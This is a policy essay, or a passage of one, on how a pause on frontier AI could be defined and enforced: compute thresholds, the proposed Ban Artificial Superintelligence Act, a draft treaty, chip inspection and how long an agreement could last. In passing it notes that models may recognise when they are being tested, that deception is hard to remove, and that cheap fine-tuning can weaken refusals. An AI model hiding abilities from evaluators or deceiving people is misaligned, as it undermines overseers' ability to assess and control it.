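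AI meets the condition on the number of actors better than it meets the others. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money that only a small group of companies can do it, so frontier AI development is closer in size to mirror-life research than to embryo editing. According to the Fudan analysis, no pause could cover all of the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups working on AI. That is true of AI research in general, but a pause at the frontier would not need to cover these groups until they caught up. Open-weight models are narrowing the gap, so the number of developers a pause would have to cover would grow the longer it lasted.

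Far more money is at stake in AI than in any of the biological episodes. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, nearly 4,000 times what the recombinant DNA patent earned, and by Axios's estimate roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

State rivalry is strong in AI, though it played no serious part in the biological episodes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". In May 2026, the US Defense Department agreed to put eight companies' AI systems on its classified networks. A government that relies on these models has a reason to resist a pause and is better able to hide work that would violate one.

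It is harder to judge whether the leading researchers would stop. They are unusually open about their fears, and the researcher in Fortune said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But signing the July statement committed nobody to anything, whereas the people who signed the Berg letter in 1974 were postponing their own experiments. Even without such a commitment, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the July statement, by a rough count that thezvi reproduces.

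An AI researcher who stops work also has less effect than Adamala and Glass had when they gave up work on the mirror cell. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to a race he thought was gambling with people's lives, but the company has more than 5,000 employees and can carry on without him.

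## Defining the paused activity when it is software

A government that wanted to halt AI development would have to define which work must stop. The 2014 influenza funding pause covered only three kinds of virus, but its wording still included work that nobody had meant to stop. Software is harder to define because one program can serve many purposes, and harder to contain because it is so easy to copy. In the 1990s, the United States tried to control encryption software by law, treating it as a weapon.

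### The attempt to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so the government put strong encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies needed a State Department licence to export it, and could usually get one only for weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found one in roughly eight days by trying them on idle computers.

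In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Friends posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation. The export controls also did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

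Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech, and then that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeal panel agreed by two to one in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules so that, from January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they told officials where to find it. Bernstein's case therefore never produced a binding appeal ruling, though a different appeal court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

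The controls partly served the government's purpose, because large companies obeyed them and kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. But by 1999 a survey at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States, so foreign customers had many alternatives. The weakened encryption also outlived the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it.

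Once PGP was public, officials could threaten its author and restrain companies, but they couldn't recall the program, and they couldn't recall an open-weight model either. The comparison doesn't hold before release, because one person wrote PGP on a home computer, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips to train. A government may therefore be able to prevent the next training run even if it can't retrieve the last model. Such a model is also too large to export as a printed book, as PGP's source code was. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in 2025, has about 117 billion parameters, which would fill nearly 60 million pages at 2,000 to a page, although the model fits in a file of about 60 gigabytes.

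The legal comparison is also uncertain. The courts protected source code largely because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a model's billions of parameters that way, so a law against publishing them might survive a court challenge even though the encryption rules did not. A law against publishing training methods would be much more like the rules Bernstein challenged.

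### Training compute

The easiest quantity to put in a rule is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it before they start, outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

Several governments have set thresholds for training compute, though so far these trigger duties rather than a halt. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A Senate bill from later in 2025 would define an advanced AI system as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train,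 and would let the responsible cabinet secretary propose a replacement definition.

A compute limit misses small models with dangerous specialised abilities, which is why the 2023 order had a separate limit for biology. It can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model then gets some benefit from the larger model's compute, which isn't counted in its own total. Developers can also improve a finished model by connecting it to tools or letting it reason for longer. A compute limit also covers large, harmless runs, such as training a model to generate video.

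### How the limit erodes

A fixed limit also weakens with age, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose that a capability needs 10^26 operations today and that the requirement falls g-fold each year. After t years it needs

10^26 / g^t.

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A law that banned training runs of 10^26 operations or more would by then no longer prevent anyone from building the model its drafters were worried about. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to a third every year, and each cut would bring smaller developers under the law.

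The figure of 3 is close to the most widely cited estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Its range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a g of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that g had reached about 4.

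Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can break into a computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), found that many of the gains appear only in large models and that small ones have improved much more slowly. If so, g depends on model size, and a low compute limit should erode more slowly than a high one.

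On the other hand, AI now does part of the research. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's role in the company's research. That estimate is of general capability and can't be converted directly into g. But if the search for better algorithms also went twice as fast, two years of progress would fit into one, and a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold.

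| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Needed after two years | Time until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 years |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |

The falling price of using AI, which people sometimes quote as a measure of training compute, also reflects cheaper chips, companies serving more customers at once, and competition cutting their margins. Training compute can even rise while the price falls, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheaper to run.

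### Measured capability and listed traits

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so a rule could refer to the ability itself, as OpenAI's framework does with its Critical threshold. But tests come after at least some of the training, so a developer may learn that a model crosses the threshold only by making it. Tests can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended system, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails may have lacked the right tools or instructions, or may have recognised that it was being tested. A rule that requires proof of danger will therefore miss some dangerous models, while one that requires proof of safety could stop nearly all development.

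The most ambitious attempt to write such definitions into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It has three parts, each with its own criterion.

The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' press release, which defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier, used a wider definition. It included systems that only match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Quite a few existing models might fit that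 description. The later wording is less likely to cover them, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain and which humans to compare the system with.

The second part is a temporary pause on advanced AI. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Officials could meet this condition, like the one for lifting the 2014 funding pause, without learning anything new about the danger. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violating the Act could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t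 take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The third part bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
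- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with the listed traits, even for internal use, so the ban would also cover companies that keep their strongest models to themselves. A list of traits can also cover a small model that falls below a compute limit. But it omits dangers that nobody thought to list, and some of the listed traits are common. For example, a chatbot that bluffs well at poker can deceive humans, and an AI agent that edits its own settings arguably modifies its own functions.

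### Would the Act outlaw existing systems?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the main objection, that the frontier laboratories' current models already have the banned traits. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they wrote that AI models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of banned traits. It is debatable whether the doubling that METR found amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

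The sponsors could reply that "automate" means doing the whole job, which no public model is known to do. The wording that Reason quotes doesn't require that reading, and few companies would risk their engineers going to prison by relying on it. The sponsors could also reply that the bill is partly meant to stop current work. Casar said it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of humans. According to the one-page summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect developers to alter some existing models and keep them in service. That would be difficult for a trait like deception, which developers have no reliable way to remove.

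Reason's objection therefore seems to read the bill's text correctly, but it doesn't show that the coverage is a mistake. Anyone who believes today's frontier models are already too dangerous should want a law that covers them. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the prospect of medical breakthroughs. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a ban on possession, which, read literally, could apply to a hospital or to anyone with a downloaded model on an office computer.

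Some people who worry about AI think the Act goes too far. The critic Gary Marcus, quoted in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad", though he found parts of the bill defensible. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for something more measured. Both versions of the bill remain in committee. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would only encourage superintelligence.

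### Purpose and type of research

A narrower rule could target what developers are trying to do. Casar has talked since November about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him saying that the September bill already targets recursive self-improvement. But Reason found the term only once in the text, with no definition, and the bill covers systems based on what they are able to do. A rule based on purpose would apply only when someone was using a system for recursive self-improvement, so a company could keep selling a coding model that its own researchers were forbidden to use to develop the next version.

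Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Inspectors can't see intentions, but they can ask why a small dye works needs tonnes of a nerve gas ingredient. To apply a similar test to AI, inspectors would have to establish what a laboratory is doing with its chips, which is harder because ordinary programming and AI research involve much the same activity. An engineer who asks a model to speed up some code may be improving a shopping website or the software that trains the next model, and at a company that does both, possibly the two at once. A purpose rule would miss people who hide or misdescribe their aims. It could also catch a safety researcher who uses AI agents to test other models. An exception for safety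 would avoid this, but it would give laboratories a reason to call their work safety research.

The remaining option is to forbid certain kinds of research, regardless of who does it or why. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines this approach with limits on compute. It would restrict algorithmic research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training large models without large data centres. These restrictions address the erosion problem directly, but they require regulating ideas.

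| Definition | Rule or draft | What it misses | What it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act (10^25); 2025 Senate bill (10^26) | Small specialist models, distillation, better algorithms | Large runs for harmless uses |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's framework; the Act's ban on superintelligence | Abilities that tests fail to reveal | Useful models, if developers have to prove safety |
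| Listed traits | The Act's precursor characteristics | Dangers that nobody listed | Existing models; trivial forms of a trait |
| Purpose | Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement | Hidden or mixed aims | Safety research that uses AI |
| Type of research | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Secret work on a few chips | Efficiency research with ordinary uses |

These definitions can be combined. A compute limit could serve as a simple first filter, and models above it could then be tested for capabilities. But all of these definitions apply mainly to what developers do next.

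### What a later pause cannot reach

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed their treaty's limit of 10^24, so a developer could not lawfully train either model under it. People could still have copies of both, because the files are on an unknown number of machines.

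Running a downloaded model takes far less equipment than making one. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Altering it also takes little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each word fragment of text. The model uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, so training it further on a billion fragments would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, or 0.3% of the level at which the treaty would start to monitor a new run. Someone could use that much training to weaken a model's refusals or to teach it a speciality, much as one team did with the biological model Evo 2.

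Published training methods are just as hard to withdraw, though only people with enough chips and skill can apply them. Like the officials who pursued Zimmermann, a government could punish somebody for the publication but could not undo it.

A pause that begins after strong models have been published could still accomplish a good deal. Offering an old model to millions of people requires a data centre, which inspectors can find. If training stops at the frontier, the published models also stop improving, except through modifications. But every strong model that developers publish before a pause raises the level of capability that the pause has to accept, so timing matters more than it did for the biological moratoria that could wait for a meeting or a review.

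### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else did. Their proposed treaty would divide training into three bands.

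| Compute for a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

They propose a limit so far below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. By their figures, with g = 3, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. R1 came out in January 2025, so developers may already be able to do this.

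The halt would last until researchers had solved the main problems of alignment, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and the United States' lead, and that it would hurt financial markets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think that a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable and that nobody is on course to align superintelligence in time. Readers who think the risk is much smaller, or that companies will manage it as they go, will think the halt gives up too much, and the treaty's technical details won't change their minds.

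### What inspectors can check

Chips are the best thing to inspect. They are expensive and specialised, a few companies make them, and frontier training needs thousands in one place, where they use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and tracking new ones from the factory. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

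Under that allowance, a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s could do some training that ought to be monitored, but it would be too slow to usefully break the main prohibition. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a format commonly used for training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. A hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 in about two weeks if their owners could link them without losing speed. Slow connections make that difficult at present, and the treaty would restrict the sort of research that addresses this problem.

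Better algorithms would undermine the allowance faster than smuggling would. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year, after four years the same 16 chips could train, in 18 days, the equivalent of a model that takes 10^24 operations today.

Checking what chips are doing is harder than checking where they are. Inspectors would first have to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because the model spends much of its training producing answers for a program to grade. From outside, this can look like serving customers. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could report how the chips are used. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. That access could expose trade and military secrets, and each side would worry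 about what the other's inspectors were learning.

Inspectors can't tell from chips or data centres whether somebody has had a good idea, so the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers for its limits on research. These are useful against a large programme but much less so against three people with a permitted cluster. Earlier in 2025, two of the treaty's drafters had listed the basic questions as unanswered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), their catalogue of some 400 research questions, includes how viable compute governance is, how controls on chips could support a long moratorium, and what other means of control exist.

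### How long an agreement could last

Even perfect records of every chip would not keep an agreement stable if the number of chips kept growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in which two countries stop training stronger models but keep building data centres. In this model, a country that cheated after two years would have far more computing power than one that cheated at the start, so it would advance faster, and the other would have less time to detect the breach and respond.

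In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months and the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. After two years, compute is 16 times greater and research at the same level of capability is four times as fast. The follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. That source of progress shrinks as the follower gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. By month 24 of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months.

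With a shorter warning, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. The agreement can hold voluntarily as long as that spending is no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

| Version of the example | How long cooperation can hold |
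|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

None of these versions lasts as long as the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses for comparison. Closely matched rivals would have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

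These dates are misleadingly precise because they follow from invented national payoffs and a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the time available to answer a secret advance by the leader stays fixed at 12 months, and acknowledges that the agreement could fail sooner if that time shrank too. Mutual racing remains possible throughout, even when cooperation could work. Whatever the exact numbers, a pause that freezes training but lets countries accumulate chips gets harder to sustain, so negotiators would do well to limit chips too, or at least to agree in advance on how monitoring will grow. Better algorithms from permitted research would presumably shorten the time a pause could last even further.

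### The cost of restricting research

American policy on pathogens leaves computation almost entirely alone, and the draft treaty goes nearly to the other extreme. Its research limits could block useful work, although its drafters call them narrowly targeted. A method that trains a frontier model with a third of the compute may also let a university train a model of crop diseases that it could not otherwise afford. Safety work is also hard to separate. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A committee sorting such research in advance would misclassify much of it.

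The other objection is free speech. A government that required researchers to get permission before publishing an algorithm would be doing roughly what the judge in Bernstein's case found unconstitutional. American law does have a stricter precedent, the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. The act remains in force, but the courts never finally decided whether the government can use it to stop publication by people who worked from public sources.

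Governments could avoid part of this problem by regulating experiments instead of papers. Running a large cluster is conduct, much like handling a virus, and funders can attach conditions to their grants. People could still write about algorithms and test them on a few chips, so a compute limit would still become less effective over time, but more slowly.

How much that matters depends on the length of the pause. With g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of nine in two years, and negotiators could allow for that by setting the compute limit low. Over ten years it would fall by a factor of about 59,000. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need 1.7 × 10^21, which the 16 unmonitored chips could perform in about two and a half days. Progress might well slow long before then, especially if nobody could test new methods at large scale. But people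 who want a halt lasting decades can't count on that, so they have to defend limits on research. Those who want a year or two to work on safety could probably manage without such limits.
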